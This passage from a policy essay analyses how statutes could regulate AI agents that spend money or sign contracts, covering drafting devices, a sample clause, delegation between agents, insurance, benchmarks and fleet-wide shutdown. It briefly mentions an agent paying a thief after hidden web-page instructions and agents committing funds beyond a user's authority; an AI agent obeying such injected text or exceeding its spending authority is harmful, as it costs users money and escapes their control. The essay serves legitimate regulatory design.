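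Hadfield and Clark prefer this to relying on technical standards bodies, as the EU does. Those bodies' committees consist mostly of industry employees, who end up deciding questions of values, such as what counts as discrimination, in documents that the public has to buy. (Hadfield and Clark had their own industry ties, to OpenAI and Anthropic.)

The risk is capture, because a company that chooses and pays its regulator has a reason to pick a lenient one. The government can prevent this only if it can measure the outcome. For payments it often can, since customers dispute wrong charges within weeks. A catastrophe that has never happened has no rate to measure, so a lenient regulator looks as good as a strict one. New Zealand's private building certifiers worked under similar conditions, because rot in the buildings they approved stayed hidden for years.

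### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose regulating how the agent itself behaves. They argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when a user orders them to. An employee may refuse to help an employer commit fraud, but an agent that obeys every order removes that safeguard. They suggest the law could give agents legal duties without giving them rights.

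Developers could load a new legal rule into every agent overnight, which could make frequent revision of the law much easier. This works best for prescriptive rules. An agent can check a payment against a limit, but to comply with a duty of reasonable care it has to predict what a court would decide, and there are few precedents. Someone also has to check that agents obey, even when the rule is precise. Waymo meant its cars to stop for school buses, but a software update made them drive past.

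### Eight drafting devices

These proposals are mostly compatible, and a drafter can put them into practice with a fairly small set of devices.

| Device | What the statute fixes | What it leaves open | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of care | Who owes the duty | What counts as careful | People can't tell in advance what it requires |
| Agency rules that expire | The end date | What comes next | The agency renews them without thinking, or misses the date |
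| Threshold an agency can update | What to measure | The number | The measure stops tracking the danger |
| Pre-approved change plan | The need for approval in advance | The changes and tests, which the company proposes | The company needs a change it didn't foresee |
| Revisable operating conditions | The duty to obey them | The conditions | Officials favour one company or change the terms abruptly |
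| Safety case | The claim a company must prove | The argument and evidence | Nobody at the regulator can judge it |
| Safe harbour | One practice that is enough | Other ways to comply | Companies stick to the practice after better ones appear |
| Incident reporting | What to report, and when | How the regulator responds | Many small losses go unreported |

A general duty probably lasts longest, because it doesn't have to mention any technology. The main objection is that it may not give people fair notice of what the law requires, which is why Montana's speed law was struck down. That case concerned criminal punishment, so a drafter can reduce the problem by reserving fines for breaches of specific rules. Under the general duty, injured people could claim compensation and a regulator could order changes. This arrangement deters less when victims are unlikely to sue.

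A drafter who gives a rule an expiry date has to decide what happens if the agency hasn't renewed or replaced it by then. An agency may be short of staff or, like the CFTC in late 2025, have only one commissioner. If a duty of care still applies after the rule expires, the delay doesn't leave a complete gap. How long a rule should last depends on how fast it becomes outdated. In the earlier cost example with 10 million decisions a year, the rule breaks even only if it is revised at least every two and a half years, or about every 15 months if the pace of change doubles.

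The choice of what a threshold measures matters more than the number. A limit on how much money an agent can spend stays useful longer than a compute threshold, because a $500 loss is the same to the user however capable the agent is. An agency should also be able to both raise and lower a threshold, which the FRONTIER bill does not allow.

Someone also has to judge whether a company has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could form that opinion only because Anthropic gave it private data. A statute that lets companies judge whether they have crossed a threshold should therefore give an outside reviewer the right to see the evidence.

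A company can use a change plan for improvements it can describe in advance and revisable conditions like Zoox's for those it can't. A small firm may not be able to afford either option, or a lawyer to write a safety case. A safe harbour helps such a firm most, since it can follow a published list. But large firms are likely to influence that list and may fill it with what they already do, so the list ought to expire sooner than the rest of the law.

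Incident reports are useful only if regulators also know how much companies use their agents. Fifty wrong payments may be an excellent record for a provider that handled a million payments and a terrible one for a provider that handled a thousand.

### A sample clause

Here is an invented clause for agents that spend money and sign contracts. It combines a general duty with a few rules.

> 1. An agent is software that can spend a user's money or make contracts for a user. A provider is a business that offers an agent to users.
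> 2. A provider must take reasonable care to prevent its agent from spending money or making contracts without the user's authority.
> 3. An agent must ask its user before making any payment above $200.
> 4. A provider has taken reasonable care if its agent makes unauthorised payments no more often than a careful human assistant would.
> 5. A provider must report any incident that costs a user more than $10,000 within 72 hours of discovering it.
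> 6. The agency may raise or lower these figures. Each figure expires after 15 months unless the agency renews it. The duty of care does not expire.

The definition describes what the software can do instead of how it works, as the 1999 American model statute on electronic contracts does. If an agent paid a thief because of hidden instructions on a web page, that would count as spending without authority. The clause works reasonably well for an agent that buys a pair of shoes.

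#### Tasks that last for weeks

An agent organising a conference for a user over six weeks could make 300 payments of $190 each, spending $57,000 without asking for approval. Citigroup's limit had the same flaw, because it applied to each stock rather than to the whole basket. A three-year phone contract at $150 a month would not need approval either, although it commits the user to $5,400.

Lowering the limit to $20 would only bury the user in requests. It is better to limit the whole task:

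> 3. Before a task begins, the user must set a limit on the total amount the agent may commit, including future payments under any contract, and a date on which the agent's authority ends. Only a person may raise the limit or extend the date.

The user now makes one decision that merits thought. The statute no longer sets a dollar figure for payments, so the agency has one fewer number to revise. The end date matters because circumstances can change during a long task. For example, the conference might be cancelled, and an agent without that information would keep booking hotel rooms. The provider might also replace the underlying model partway through, but the duty of care already requires the provider to test the new model first.

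#### Agents that hire other agents

Now suppose the conference agent hires a travel agent and a catering agent, both AI agents from other companies. The catering agent's user is the conference agent, so under the original approval rule one piece of software could approve the other's payments. Under the new rule only a person can raise a limit, but the conference agent could still give each of the other two a budget equal to its own $60,000. The three could then commit a total of $180,000.

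Responsibility is also unclear. If the catering agent pays a fraudulent supplier, its provider may blame the conference agent's instructions, and the conference agent's provider may blame the catering agent. The user may never have heard of the catering company, which may not have the money to pay a claim. Another paragraph deals with both problems:

> 3A. An agent may give other agents only authority it has, and whatever they commit counts towards the same total. The provider the user dealt with is liable to the user for what all the agents do, and may recover its losses from the other providers.

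BaFin took a similar view of the monitoring that Citigroup's German company had outsourced. The paragraph also gives providers a good reason to check which agents their own agents may hire.

The burden could be heavy for a small provider, which might be liable for a much larger company's mistake. If the provider can't pay, the user is no better off. Compulsory insurance helps with both problems, as long as the amount depends on what is at stake:

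> 3B. A provider must hold insurance for at least 1 percent of the money that its agents may commit at any one time.

A start-up with 1,000 users and an average budget of $500 would need cover of $5,000. A company with 2 million users and an average budget of $5,000 would need $100 million.

The reporting rule also needs repair, because a fault that takes $60 from each of a million users never costs any one user $10,000. The threshold should apply to everything that a single fault costs, across all users and all the agents involved:

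> 5. If a fault has cost users more than $10,000 in total, the provider must report it within 72 hours of discovering the fault. Each month the provider must also report how many payments its agents made and how many were unauthorised.

#### Agents that are better than people

Suppose a careful human assistant makes one unauthorised payment in 1,000, and typical agents eventually make one in 20,000. A provider whose agents make one in 2,000 still easily meets the human benchmark, so it counts as careful under the clause, even though its agents make 5,000 unauthorised payments in every 10 million, compared with 500 for a typical provider.

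The monthly reports allow a benchmark that follows the market:

> 4. The law presumes that a provider has taken reasonable care if its rate of unauthorised payments is no higher than the current benchmark, allowing for chance. This presumption does not protect a provider that knew of a fault and left it in place.
>
> 4A. Each year the agency must set the benchmark at the rate that three-quarters of providers met in the previous year. The benchmark may never be higher than the rate of a careful human assistant. A new benchmark takes effect after six months.

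Because of the six-month delay, a rival's new release can't immediately make an agent substandard. About a quarter of providers may miss the benchmark even if the differences between them are tiny, but they lose only the presumption and can still show that they took care. If the market has only a few large providers, they might all improve slowly to keep the benchmark low, as the single firm does in the model by Kotowski and colleagues. The agency would then need the power to set a stricter benchmark.

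The allowance for chance protects small firms. A provider that handles 20,000 payments a year, and whose underlying rate of unauthorised payments matches a benchmark of one in 20,000, should expect one a year but has about a 26 percent chance of two or more. The allowance also makes it harder to catch a careless small provider from its rate alone, which is one reason to keep the duty of care and the exception for known faults.

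The user's budget should remain useful even when agents make far fewer mistakes than people, because it records what the user wants to spend.

#### Losses too large to pay

The repaired clause still relies mainly on making providers pay for harm. If a common fault emptied the budgets of all 2 million users in the example above, they would lose $10 billion, a hundred times the amount insured. Shavell's work on firms that can't pay suggests that the threat of liability does little to deter harm beyond a firm's assets. Smaller losses could also cause wider damage if many agents sold the same shares or withdrew money from the same bank at once.

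Very large fleets therefore need some approval in advance:

> 7. Before its agents may together commit more than $1 billion, a provider must satisfy the agency, in a safety case, that it can detect a fault common to many of them and stop them all. The agency may attach conditions and revise them.

The agency would need engineers who can judge such a safety case, but only for the few providers above the threshold. It could test part of the case by ordering a drill and timing how long the agents take to stop. A provider might split itself into several companies to stay below $1 billion, so the agency should count together companies under common control and agents that run on the same model.

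People who download a free model and run their own agent have no provider to insure them, report faults or stop the agent. Only the bank or card network could enforce a spending limit, so a complete law would have to put a matching duty on banks and card networks.
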